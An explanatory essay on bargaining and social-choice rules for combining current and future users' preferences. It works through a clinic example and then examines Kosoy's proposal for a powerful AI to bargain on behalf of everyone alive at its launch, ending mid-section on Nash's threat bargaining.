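# Combining the preferences of current and future users by bargaining and social choice

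## The problem and the tools used to solve it

Many decisions serve several people who want different things. Economists have two bodies of theory for turning conflicting preferences into one outcome. Bargaining theory is about what a group should settle on when any member can refuse, and social choice theory is about how to combine the members' rankings of outcomes into one. People who build AI systems face the same problem. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the examples of raters who disagree about which of two language-model answers is better, and an assistant that has to plan one holiday for a whole family. Most of the theory takes the list of members as given. The problem gets harder when the outcome will also affect people who have not joined yet or have not been born.

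Suppose two doctors at a small clinic share an AI system with a fixed amount of computing time each night. The first doctor uses it to read scans, and every extra hour is worth as much to her as the one before. The second uses it to draft letters, and each extra hour saves him less work than the one before. A third doctor will join next year and inherit whatever the first two have arranged, including contracts that are hard to undo. Before working out a fair split, someone has to decide whether the third doctor's wishes count now, what the system will do if the doctors never agree, and how much each doctor is guaranteed.

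All three doctors are *users*, people whose preferences the procedure is meant to serve. The third is a *future user* because the outcome affects her, but she has not yet joined when the others choose it. In other cases, a future user may not exist yet when the choice is made.

### Putting preferences into numbers

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that measures how much a person prefers it. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of basing these numbers on choices between lotteries. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. If a doctor is indifferent between a middling outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has utility 0.7 for her. The zero and unit are conventions, as on a thermometer, so multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive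 constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe. A utility of 0.7 for one doctor and 0.5 for another therefore does not show that the first is better off, but some rules for combining preferences rely on that comparison.

In the clinic, the first doctor, user 1, gets a fraction x of the night's computing time, and her utility is x. User 2 gets the remaining 1 − x, and his utility is √(1 − x), which rises steeply at first and then flattens as his share grows. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses the same pair of functions for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country.

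The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that an available outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, can produce. Here it is the region under a curve that runs from (1, 0), where user 1 has the whole night, to (0, 1), where user 2 has it. A coin toss for the whole night gives each user an expected utility of 0.5. An even split keeps user 1's utility at 0.5 and raises user 2's to 0.707.

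The *fallback outcome* is what happens if the users reach no agreement, and the *disagreement point* lists the utilities they get from it. If the clinic switches the system off, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Kıbrıs points out that the fallback is the only outcome any participant can bring about alone, by refusing to agree. A sensible agreement therefore leaves no participant worse off than the fallback would. The third doctor cannot veto an agreement this way, because nobody asks for her consent this year.

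An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other available outcome makes one person better off without making someone else worse off. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow repeated an argument by the economists Bergson, Lange and Samuelson that this standard cannot guide policy by itself. In the clinic, for example, every split that uses the whole night is efficient, including the one that gives user 1 everything. Efficiency therefore does not provide a *guarantee*, which is a lower bound on what a participant receives, whatever the others prefer or however many of them join.

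### Four rules for choosing one outcome

The *Nash solution* is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), this product is x√(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.667, so user 2 gets a third of the night and a utility of 0.577.

A product looks like an arbitrary thing to maximize, and the case for it rests on axioms. Nash proved that only this rule has the following four properties. (He numbered three of them, because he had already written the third below into his utility functions.)

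- The rule always picks a Pareto efficient outcome.
- If the feasible set and the disagreement point are symmetric between the users, the users get equal utilities.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility function does not change the physical outcome.
- If some outcomes become unavailable, but the fallback and the outcome that the rule had chosen remain, the rule still chooses that outcome. Kıbrıs calls this contraction independence.

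The proof is short and can be followed in the example. Dividing user 1's utilities by 0.667 and user 2's by 0.577 puts the Nash solution at (1, 1). In these units, no feasible pair of utilities adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small enough probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line on which the two utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the only possible solution for the larger set, and contraction independence then makes it the solution for the original set too.

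The same picture shows that each user gets at least half of their largest possible gain, because neither could have had more than 2 if the total never exceeds 2 and nobody falls below zero. With n users, each gets at least 1/n of their largest possible gain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists this property as midpoint domination. The guarantee matches what people could expect from a random dictator, a procedure that picks one participant by lottery and does what that person wants, if the winner leaves nothing for the rest. It weakens as n grows, which is awkward for a clinic that doesn't know how many doctors it will eventually employ.

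Nash also thought of his solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do. Kıbrıs reports a later result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that supports this view. When two people take turns making offers over how to divide a good, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Future users don't make offers, so this result gives little support for using the solution as a prediction in their case. It can only be a recommendation, like one an arbitrator might make.

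People dispute the axiom of contraction independence. Suppose a privacy rule bars user 2 from holding more than a third of the night. The rule removes every outcome he preferred to the Nash solution, yet the Nash solution doesn't change. Nash argued that two people who would accept a bargain from a large set of options should also be willing to rule out the other options beforehand. The obvious reply is that options are bargaining chips even if nobody takes them, so the rule has removed all of user 2's leverage.

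*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the first three axioms and replaces contraction independence with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, a participant should not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other participant's largest possible gain stays the same. For two people, only the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* satisfies all four conditions. It is the efficient outcome at which everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the clinic, the largest gain is 1 for each user, so the solution lies where x = √(1 − x), at x = 0.618. Under the privacy rule, user 2's largest gain drops to 0.577 and the solution moves to x = 0.791, so losing options now leaves him worse off.

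The *egalitarian solution* gives everyone the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. It also picks 0.618 here, but only because both users' largest gains equal 1. Its advantage is a stronger kind of monotonicity, meaning that nobody loses when the feasible set grows. However, it can be wasteful. Under the privacy rule, it gives each user a gain of 0.577 and leaves about a tenth of the night idle, because user 1 could use that time but user 2 could not match her gain.

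The fourth rule adds utilities. Maximizing the equal-weight sum x + √(1 − x) gives x = 0.75. John Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the naive idea of welfare as a sum had not withstood its critics, and that Bergson had recommended replacing it with a function of any form that suits one's values. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gave a new justification for the sum. In Treutlein's version, if a group's utility function treats lotteries in the same way as the members' own functions do, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, then it must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights.

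Harsanyi's theorem draws a strong conclusion from a premise that looks weak, but it does not determine the weights. In the example, the weighted sum is largest at the Nash solution if user 2's utility counts about 1.15 times as much as user 1's, and at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if it counts about 1.24 times as much. Every efficient outcome in the example maximizes some weighted sum, so the theorem rules none of them out, and someone who accepts it must still decide how to divide the gains between the users.

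### Comparable utilities and the fallback

Two changes to the example show how the rules differ. In the first, the clinic's standing policy gives user 1 a quarter of the night if the doctors fail to agree, which raises her fallback to 0.25. The second doubles user 2's utility numbers without changing what he wants.

| Rule | User 1's share, fallback (0, 0) | User 1's fallback raised to 0.25 | User 2's numbers doubled, fallback (0, 0) | Needs comparable utilities? |
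|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.667 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.714 | 0.618 | No |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.75 | 0.828 | Yes |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |

Doubling user 2's utilities does not change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Under the egalitarian rule he loses time, because each hour now counts as twice the gain and he needs fewer hours to match the other user's gain. Maximizing the sum gives him the entire night. Using the egalitarian rule or the sum therefore requires a separate reason to think that one unit of utility means the same for both people. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't require this, but they also cannot take into account that the scans may be a matter of life and death while the letters are a convenience. One can fix a common scale by convention, for instance by setting everyone's best outcome at 1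 and worst at 0, but the result then depends on that convention instead of an actual comparison of the users' gains.

The middle column shows that the fallback affects the agreement even when nobody expects the fallback to happen. Under the new policy, the Nash solution maximizes (x − 0.25)√(1 − x), and user 2's share falls from a third of the night to a quarter, although the machine and both doctors' preferences over its use are unchanged. User 1 would therefore have good reason to lobby for the policy even if she were certain of reaching an agreement.

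Such lobbying cannot change which outcome maximizes the sum, because the sum does not depend on the fallback. But that outcome can leave a person worse off than her fallback. If user 1's fallback is 0.8, she still gets 0.75, so she would do better to refuse. Rescaling the utilities first does not solve this problem. Treutlein constructs a case with two players and four possible outcomes in which both players' utilities have the same variance, so normalizing by variance weights them equally. Both players get 0 without a compromise, but the normalized sum is highest for an outcome worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second. Treutlein concludes that a compromise should come from a bargaining solution, because rational players will not join a deal they expect to leave them worse off.

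A defender of the sum can accept the example and reject the conclusion. On Harsanyi's approach, the sum expresses what is best for the group as a whole, and the fact that someone would rather veto that judgement is no objection to it. The disagreement is about whether the procedure needs the participants' consent, which is hard to settle for people who cannot yet consent to anything.

All four rules also assume that users report their preferences truthfully. User 2's square-root utility makes him indifferent between a sure quarter of the night and a coin toss for all of it. The Nash solution gives him a third instead of a half because of this caution. If he claims to value every hour equally, the Nash solution moves to an even split and his true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707. Kıbrıs cites a result by Crawford and Varian that under the Nash rule each bargainer does best to report the least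 cautious version of their preferences, whatever the other reports, and that a single good is then divided equally.

### Arrow's theorem and two ways around it

The clinic might prefer to have people rank the options instead of using numbers. Suppose three doctors rank plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle.

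Arrow's theorem extends this problem beyond majority voting. It applies to any procedure that turns every possible set of individual rankings, by at least two people over at least three options, into one consistent group ranking. If the group ranks A above B whenever everybody does, and its ranking of A against B depends only on how the individuals rank those two, then the procedure must have a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

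Most discussion concerns the second requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* notes how little anyone has said in its favour. In its example, the American presidential election of 2000, the condition forbids the ranking of Gore against Bush from depending on what voters thought of Nader, although Nader was on the ballot. (Nash's contraction independence, which often goes by the same name, is a different condition about removing options while preferences stay fixed.) Some voting rules do not satisfy the condition. The Borda count, for example, awards points by position on each ballot, so how far apart a voter ranks two options matters as well as their order.

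The encyclopedia repeats a remark that the theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information. Utilities add information, but even cardinal utilities, whose differences are meaningful, are not quite enough on their own. If there are only two options, A and B, and each person's utilities can be rescaled or shifted separately, a preference for A over B can be given any size, so only the ranking is meaningful. One remedy is to make utilities comparable between people, so that a large gain for one person can outweigh a small loss for another, as in the weighted sum.

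The other remedy is to measure gains from a fixed third point. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume that one alternative, which they call the origin, is among the worst states for every individual. They use it to extend Nash's idea from picking one bargain to ranking social states, and they prove that the resulting function meets several criteria of rationality. With a fixed origin, the ratio between a person's gain from A and their gain from B stays the same when their utility is rescaled.

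The clinic example shows how the Nash ranking violates Arrow's condition. Moving from x = 0.667 to x = 0.75 multiplies user 1's gain by 1.125 and user 2's by 0.866. The product is 0.97, so 0.667 ranks higher. If user 1's fallback is 0.25, the same move multiplies her gain by 1.2 and the product becomes 1.04, so 0.75 does. Neither doctor has changed their mind about which split is better. The group's ranking changed because it depends on a third alternative, the fallback, and Arrow's condition prohibits this. The method therefore needs a fallback whose influence is justified. One candidate is a state that is plainly among the worst for everyone, which is easier to identify for three doctors than for people who may never exist.

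### Three ways to count a future user

The tools described so far work for any number of participants, but someone must first decide who the participants are. A procedure can include the third doctor in three ways, and her share depends greatly on which one it uses.

It can count her only through what living people want for her. If the first two doctors care only about themselves, they divide the whole night and she gets nothing. If user 1 wants to keep some time free for a newcomer, that wish becomes part of user 1's utility function, where it competes with the scans. *Aggregation* calls preferences about what other people receive *nosy*, whether they reflect a concern for fairness or plain meddling. With this method, nobody has to guess what a stranger wants, but the stranger is guaranteed nothing, and what she gets depends partly on how strong her sympathizers' bargaining position is.

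Alternatively, a representative or an estimate can stand in for her. The clinic writes down a utility function on her behalf and bargains as if she were present. If the clinic estimates that she will value every hour equally, as user 1 does, the three-way Nash solution with a fallback of zero for everyone gives her 0.4 of the night, with 0.4 for user 1 and 0.2 for user 2. If it estimates a square-root utility function like user 2's, she gets 0.25. Changing the estimated shape of her utility function therefore cuts her share by more than a third, and she can't correct the estimate if it is wrong.

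Treutlein studies an extreme case of bargaining with absent parties. His agents live in parts of the universe so distant that they can never communicate, so each has to choose a compromise based on its beliefs about who the others are and what they want. The gains from compromise shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the other party exists. In his example with square-root returns, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of that confidence. He also finds it unclear what the disagreement point should be when there is no actual negotiation to break down. Both difficulties also arise in bargaining with people who may or may not exist in fifty years.

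An estimate also has to include the number of future users, which affects the rules' results differently. Treutlein considers three players who bargain over one unit of surplus, two of whom want the same thing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the pair's shared goal half of the surplus, and the Nash solution gives it two thirds. He counts this in favour of Nash, since two people's interests ought to weigh more than one's. But suppose the clinic expects ten future doctors who would all benefit from the same block of reserved time and who value every hour of it equally. The Nash solution then reserves 87% of the night for them, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reserves 41% however many they are, and neither result seems satisfactory when the number of doctors is a forecast.

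The remaining option is to wait and admit her as a full participant when she arrives, so that nobody has to estimate her preferences. The Nash solution for the three doctors gives her time taken from both of the others. This agrees with population monotonicity, which requires that nobody already present gain when a newcomer arrives and resources do not grow. However, her share depends on the fallback if renegotiation fails. If the system is switched off, she can expect her 0.4, but if last year's split stays in force, any time for her comes out of someone else's fallback, so both of the others can refuse and she gets nothing. Users 1 and 2 can foresee this, which gives them a reason to sign long contracts before she arrives.

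## One bargain among everyone alive at an AI's launch

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a bargain like the clinic's in which every living person is a user and they bargain over what a very powerful AI does with the world. She proposed it in an online discussion that Wei Dai had started. Dai argued that most people take their moral beliefs from the groups in which they compete for status, and that few are eager to correct those beliefs by reasoning. He worried that an AI that served such people faithfully could still produce a terrible future, and part of him feared many such futures more than one in which an AI killed everyone.

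Kosoy replied that there is a limit to how bad such a future would be, because the AI could build a private utopia for each person, as isolated from everyone else's as that person wants. She argued that any reasonable way of combining preferences should at least match this easily imagined outcome. She also wanted a method that people would agree to use. It should be acceptable to her, to the vast majority of people and to key stakeholders, meaning much better than extinction and not worth starting a war or an AI race to improve on. It should also capture as many mutual gains as possible and be an obvious enough choice for people to coordinate on.

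### Extinction as the fallback

In Kosoy's bargain, the fallback outcome is that everyone dies. She calls this the natural choice if one assumes that people who fail to build an AI with the right aims will get one with the wrong aims. The shorthand for this is "paperclips", after an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Under that assumption, a failure to agree would actually lead to extinction, just as it would have led to the machine being switched off in the clinic. The AI could represent the fallback by considering what would happen if it pursued some goal unrelated to human wishes. Kosoy describes this as weird and risky, but workable as a first approximation.

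Unlike the clinic's standing policy, extinction also leaves people little to lobby for, because wealth and office help nobody if everyone is dead. But disagreement may not lead to extinction. If governments would instead go on running the world much as they do now, some people may do better without a deal than under one in which gains are measured from extinction, so they have a reason to refuse. Kosoy mentioned one alternative, in which the AI does whatever a randomly chosen user wants, and elsewhere she has proposed a fallback that leaves out one person at a time.

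With extinction as the fallback, the bargain guarantees each user an outcome they consider no worse than death. This is a weak guarantee, since even a miserable life would meet it if the user slightly preferred that life to death.

### People whom others hate

The low bar matters most for people with enemies. Someone in the discussion asked what would happen if a large group wanted the AI to simulate a particular person in order to punish the simulation, and only that person and a few others objected.

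The Nash solution can make one person's life worse because someone else would enjoy it. Suppose Alice gets a utility of 1 from a good life and a further 2 if Bob's life is bad. Bob gets 1 from a good life and 0 from a bad one, and both get 0 if everyone dies. If the AI gives Alice a good life and makes Bob's life bad with probability p, her expected utility is 1 + 2p and his is 1 − p. The product (1 + 2p)(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/4, so the Nash solution gives Bob a one-in-four chance of a bad life. Alice's expected utility is then 1.5 and Bob's is 0.75, which is still better for him than everyone dying.

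Bob fares much worse if he has more enemies. If ten people feel as Alice does, her factor enters the product ten times, and the Nash solution harms Bob with probability 0.86. With a hundred such people, the probability is 0.985. Kosoy warned that under Nash bargaining, a famous or infamous person whom millions want to hurt might end up below the private-utopia floor, though still better off than dead.

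She expected the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to protect such people better, because it essentially maximizes a minimum over all users, and adding people with the same wish does not change that minimum. In the example, Alice's largest possible gain is 3 and Bob's is 1, so the rule sets (1 + 2p)/3 equal to 1 − p. This gives p = 0.4, however many enemies Bob has. He does worse than under the Nash solution if Alice is his only enemy, but better if he has two or more.

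Kosoy thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution should deliver the floor unless enormous differences between users' largest gains somehow disrupt it. The example suggests that smaller differences can disrupt it too. Alice's largest gain is only three times Bob's, but Bob still falls 40% short of the good life that a private utopia would have given him.

### Bargaining twice

Kosoy then found a better solution, which runs the bargain twice and leaves most nosy preferences out of the first round. She writes xᵢ for everything that user i experiences, x₋ᵢ for the experiences of all the other users, and y for whatever else people care about that nobody can observe directly. An operator Dᵢ, which she calls "denosing", then changes user i's utility function u as follows:

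(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

Here x′ ranges over every possible combination of experiences for the other users. The new function uses user i's actual experiences and the actual state of the unobserved things, but it replaces everyone else's experiences with the ones user i would most like them to have. Its value therefore doesn't depend on what actually happens to the others.

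In the first round, the users bargain with these altered functions, and the disagreement point is everyone's death. The AI then uses the original utility functions, including nosy preferences, to calculate each user's utility from the result. Those utilities become the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses the original functions.

In the first round, Alice's altered function counts Bob's life as bad whatever happens to him, so she scores 3 as long as her own life is good. Bob scores 1 as long as his own life is good. Both can reach their maximum at once, and the first bargain gives each of them a good life, with true utilities of (1, 1). In the second round, Alice could gain only by making Bob's life worse, which would take him below his new fallback of 1. The final outcome is therefore also (1, 1), and it would be the same with a million people like Alice.

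The second round allows trades that both users want. In Kosoy's example, two users each have a private utopia containing something that its owner cares little about but the other user strongly dislikes. Suppose each user's utility would be 1 without these features, and each feature adds 0.1 to its owner's utility and subtracts 0.3 from the other user's. The first round keeps both features, because neither user's altered function depends on what is in the other's utopia, so each user ends up with 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The second round removes both features, which raises each user's utility to 1.

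Trades of this sort could matter a great deal if people share some goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues against futures in which each individual has total control of their own resources, because each would prefer that everyone else contribute to what they all value. Suppose a hundred people each control one unit of resources. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if she spends it on herself, and 0.05 to every one of the hundred if she spends it on a cause they all support. Acting alone, each spends her unit on herself and gets 1. If they all contribute to the cause, each gets 5. People in completely separate utopias would miss this gain, but Kosoy's bargain could capture it, since the AI carries out what the users agree on and nobody can withhold a contribution. The AI would then have the role that Forethought gives to a government with the power to tax.

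The two-round version also weakens the original guarantee. Suppose Alice instead gets nothing from Bob's suffering but loses 5 if his life is good. The first round still gives both of them good lives, so Alice's true utility is 1 − 5 = −4, which is below the 0 she gets if everyone dies. The second round can't help her, because Bob will refuse anything that makes his life worse. The guarantee of an outcome no worse than death therefore holds only for the altered utility functions, and Alice would rather that nobody had launched the AI. Kosoy can accept this, since she asks for the agreement of only the vast majority. But protecting Bob this way means that some people would not consent to the procedure, and Kosoy relies on consent when she decides who counts as a user.

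### Why only the living count

The users in this proposal are only the people alive when the AI launches. The position of everyone who comes later, including whatever humans may eventually become, depends entirely on what the users want for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the same boundary in his proposal.

Kosoy gave two reasons for including only people alive at launch. The technical reason is that the AI can access and stably refer to only people who exist. The other is that launching the AI requires only existing people's agreement. She added that future people have nothing to worry about if existing people want them to be treated well, because existing people's utility functions already include that wish.

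We can use the formula to test that last claim. Suppose Carol will be born after the launch. Alice gets 1 from a good life and a further 2 if Carol's life is bad, while Bob gets 1 from a good life and a further 2 if Carol's life is good. Denosing overrides only preferences about the experiences of other users. Carol is not a user, so her life belongs to y, and denosing leaves Alice's and Bob's preferences about it unchanged. If q is the probability that Carol's life is bad, the Nash solution maximizes (1 + 2q)(3 − 2q), which gives q = 1/2, and the second round changes nothing. If Bob got only a further 0.5 from Carol's life being good, she would certainly have a bad life.

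If Carol had been a user, she would have been certain of a good life, even with the same friend and the same enemy. Living people can protect her only as far as their sympathy outweighs other living people's hostility or convenience. Kosoy conceded something close to this. Asked whether people might fill their private utopias with low-status people to lord it over, she answered that the rules would allow this, though they would stop anyone from simulating an existing person without that person's consent. She agreed that it could be bad but said she still preferred it to extinction, assuming she got a private utopia of her own.

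How much sympathy people have for strangers is an empirical question, and Kosoy's guess is discouraging for Carol. Kosoy thinks that most people do not care much about what happens "far" from them, in a non-physical sense, although they may pretend to. She used this to argue that private utopias come close to the best outcome from each person's point of view. But most future people will be far from most users in this sense, so the same indifference that strengthens the case for private utopias also weakens the protection that future people get from users' preferences.

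The two reasons for the boundary also support different conclusions. The technical one explains why the AI cannot consult Carol at the launch, but it doesn't justify excluding her permanently, because the AI can refer to her as easily as to anyone else once she is born. The appeal to consent does support permanent exclusion, because she can't obstruct a launch that took place before her birth. But a newborn baby can't obstruct it either, and neither can most adults who have no political influence. Kosoy counts them all as users, so she must be relying on some idea of fairness among the living as well as on who has leverage. A critic can ask why that idea shouldn't also cover people born after the launch.

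### Admitting newcomers in later rounds

A commenter named Joe gave the example of a hypothetical vote. Suppose 90% of the users want to repeat the bargain periodically and admit future people as users once they exist. The other 10% will accept this only if they keep their bargaining power in every later round. Joe argued that if the process repeats, the people who won't give up power end up with nearly all of it, although most of the original users wanted the opposite. The majority can't prevent this by refusing to agree, because the fallback also fixes the future permanently. He concluded that anyone who wants future people to have an equal footing has to build it in at the start, since any share below 100% shrinks towards zero over time.

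If a tenth of the power still shared is permanently withheld in each round, the amount left to share after k rounds is 0.9^k of the original amount. That is about 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

Kosoy answered that the 10% would, roughly, keep their 10% of the power forever. She thought this was acceptable in exchange for their agreement, and was not sure any workable alternative would avoid even bigger problems. She also rejected the premise of repeated rounds, because the first bargain decides the outcome permanently, at least in the mathematical ideal that a real system would approximate.

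If only the original 10% hold on to their power, 90% remains open to newcomers in every later round. The shared part falls to 35% only if a new group withholds power each time. A single bargain could prevent this by barring later users from withholding anything, provided that enough of the first users care about the matter to make concessions in exchange for such a rule.

Joe then withdrew part of his objection. He wrote that if people can design a mechanism that serves everyone better, the first bargain should find it. If they can't, or if the 10% would reject it, building it in beforehand would lose the 10%'s agreement. He said he had only meant that the first bargain might decide on further rounds, and he no longer thought the point especially significant.

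He may have conceded too much. The first bargain finds every improvement for the users, who are the people alive at the launch. If a later vote would be worth a great deal to people born afterwards but nothing to anyone alive at the launch, the bargainers have no reason to provide for it, however well informed they are. His original complaint, that equal standing must exist from the start or not at all, still holds for anyone who thinks future people have a claim of their own.

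Settling everything once also binds the living users' later selves. Dai said he did not know what his values were or should be, and gave significant credence to something near utilitarianism. He wanted a world that would not be a huge disappointment by whatever values he eventually settled on. He guessed that a utilitarian would find the private utopias almost as disappointing as extinction, compared with a universe filled with as much happiness as possible. Kosoy replied that the vast majority of people are not utilitarians, and that if most of them turned out to be, the bargain would produce a universe that suited utilitarians fairly well. In her view people already have their values, which are largely genetic and fixed, and argument mainly changes the values they claim to have. If reflection does matter, she added, then helping a person reflect is part of serving that person properly,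 and researchers should study how to do this for one person before they turn to conflicts between people.

### People inside other people's experiences

The denosing formula assumes that one user's experiences can vary while another's stay fixed. Joe found a case where this assumption fails. Suppose Alice wants to live through Bob's suffering in complete detail, so that part of her experience amounts to a simulation of Bob in pain. Fixing Alice's experiences then also fixes the experiences of a copy of Bob.

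If the first round lets Alice decide what happens inside her own experiences, the suffering copy becomes part of the second round's disagreement point. Bob may be horrified, but he can't remove the copy unless Alice agrees. If the copy counts as Bob instead, it gets what Bob wants, and Alice has to experience Bob's pleasures when she had hoped for his pain. Joe doubted that anything like denosing could avoid leaving one of them badly off.

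Kosoy hoped to solve this in her more rigorous framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism. She thought it might be possible there to keep a user's preferences from being about whether another user's mind is being run. Almost any experience would then "satisfy" Alice's wish to watch Bob suffer, because nothing would determine which experiences count as simulations of him. She called herself cautiously optimistic, but later admitted that the framework brings in a principle that creates bigger problems than the ones it was supposed to solve here.

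Joe replied that Alice might describe her target indirectly, by wishing for an experience that comes with strong evidence that the person suffering really is Bob. An AI that can't interpret such descriptions would also have trouble with many harmless wishes that involve other people, such as wanting to spend time with the real Bob. Joe granted that this trouble would affect only the first round, because the second uses the true utility functions and can still find trades that both sides want.

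The objection applies to more cases if minds can grow, merge or overlap. Joe suggested that today's users might become parts of larger minds. Kosoy answered that the parts of a user are not users, and only the preferences of the whole person count. This settles who bargains, but it leaves such a part in the same position as Carol.

### Users who would block any agreement

One person can prevent a bargain that has to benefit everyone. An antinatalist who thinks it is wrong to bring anyone into existence may rank extinction above every future that contains people, even after careful reflection. No outcome is better than the fallback for such a user, so no outcome benefits everyone.

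Kosoy recognized that if every person on Earth is a user, some may have to be filtered out for this reason. One commenter considered it nearly certain that such people exist and asked for a principled rule for removing them, because there can be more than one way to do it. Suppose one user prefers extinction to any future in which somebody does not follow his religion, and another prefers extinction to any future in which somebody follows it. Removing either one would make agreement with the other possible, so the rule would have to determine which one to remove. There was also doubt that such people would simply be confused, because people have to think their way into many of the strangest moral positions, and very intelligent people may therefore hold more of them.

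Bargaining twice reduces the need for a filter. The first round ignores each user's demands about how other users live. The second can't collapse entirely, because the first round's result is always available and leaves everyone at the new disagreement point. The remaining problem is demands about y, the things nobody observes. For extreme cases, Kosoy suggested "amplified" denosing, which assumes that y is also as the user would like.

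Joe pointed out that the AI can't do this to everybody, because nothing would then determine y. If it did this to everyone who is too willing to let the bargain fail, it might silence altruists who worry about vast amounts of future suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, if they would really stick to their position, and she doubted that there are many. Future people could still be considerably worse off. Their lives are part of y, so amplified denosing removes a user's concern for them along with concern for everything else in y, and the users who are most willing to let the bargain fail for the sake of people like Carol are the most likely to receive it.

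### Lying to the bargain

Kosoy noted that even if an AI could learn one cooperative person's preferences, many users together would have reasons to misrepresent theirs, as the second doctor had in the clinic. She suggested giving each user a virtual "AI lawyer" that makes the best possible case for that user to the bargaining system. Nobody has an incentive to deceive their own lawyer, and skilled negotiators lose their advantage because everyone's lawyer is equally good. She did not claim the result would be the ideal bargain.

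Another comment in the discussion pointed out that the lawyers inherit their clients' incentive to lie. The most useful lie is about the fallback. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a fixed stock of resources, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If both lawyers are honest, the Nash solution gives each client half. If Alice's lawyer claims that any share below 60% would be worse for her than death, the system maximizes (x − 0.6)(1 − x), where x is Alice's share, and she gets 80%. If Bob's lawyer makes the same claim, no division satisfies both, and everyone dies. Each lawyer therefore weighs a larger share against a slightly higher chance of extinction, and the comment concluded that the chance of extinction can't be zero.

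That conclusion requires some uncertainty about what the other side will claim. Two lawyers who could predict each other perfectly might each ask for exactly half, and their claims would never conflict. Such precision is hardly plausible with billions of clients, so the worry stands. The same comment added that extinction may not be a realistic consequence of failing to agree. If the lawyers know that the real consequence is milder, they will fear a breakdown less and exaggerate their claims more, which makes a breakdown more likely.

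Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed alternatives. A less powerful AI might help scan people's minds so that the main system could inspect them directly, or it might build perfect lie detectors, although she wondered whether these would catch self-deception. The main system could learn from how people behaved before they had a reason to deceive it, if the old records contain enough information. It could also start with assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. Finally, someone might design rules that make it in people's interest to be honest, but most known rules of this kind use money, which doesn't seem applicable here, and many impossibility theorems apply to rules without it.

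Another approach is to ask users for less information. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Murthy and colleagues study a mediator who knows only the direction in which each participant would most like to move the current proposal, not how much anyone values an outcome. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the preferences, their procedure approaches a point from which no small change would help everyone. They also prove that stretching a participant's utility numbers unevenly doesn't change the result, as long as the numbers stay in the same order. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't have this property.

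This would prevent the second doctor's lie in the clinic from working, because he misstated how much he would gain from extra hours but not the direction in which he wanted to move. A user could still lie about the direction. Carol can't report a direction before she is born, so the mediator would need someone else to report one for her.

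## Fallbacks designed to resist threats and spite

In most disputes, failing to agree would not lead to extinction, and the parties have some choice over what happens if talks fail. For instance, one of the clinic's doctors could vow to unplug the machine. Because the fallback shapes the agreement, each side gains by preparing one that hurts the other side more. People who are not yet born can't prepare a fallback, so they have a particular interest in methods that do not reward threats.

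### Threats that set the disagreement point

Nash took the fallback as given in his first model of bargaining, but in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) he let the players choose it. Each player first commits to a threat, a strategy to carry out if they reach no agreement. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point, and the players then settle on the Nash solution measured from there. Both know this in advance, so each picks the threat that leads to the best final agreement for them, even if it would be a bad strategy to carry out.

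*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between these variable threats and fixed ones. With fixed threats, the situation determines what everyone gets if they don't reach an agreement. The clinic's standing policy is a fixed threat because neither doctor can change it during the talks.

The model depends heavily on people being committed to their threats. Once talks have failed, a person may prefer not to carry out her threat because doing so would hurt her. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to two people who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's one-off game.

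### The coco value

The model has a simple solution if the two players can pay each other and each values money in proportion to the amount. Game theorists call this transferable utility. Suppose the most the players can earn together is M, and their threats would give them t₁ and t₂. The Nash solution then splits the surplus over the threats equally, so player 1 gets

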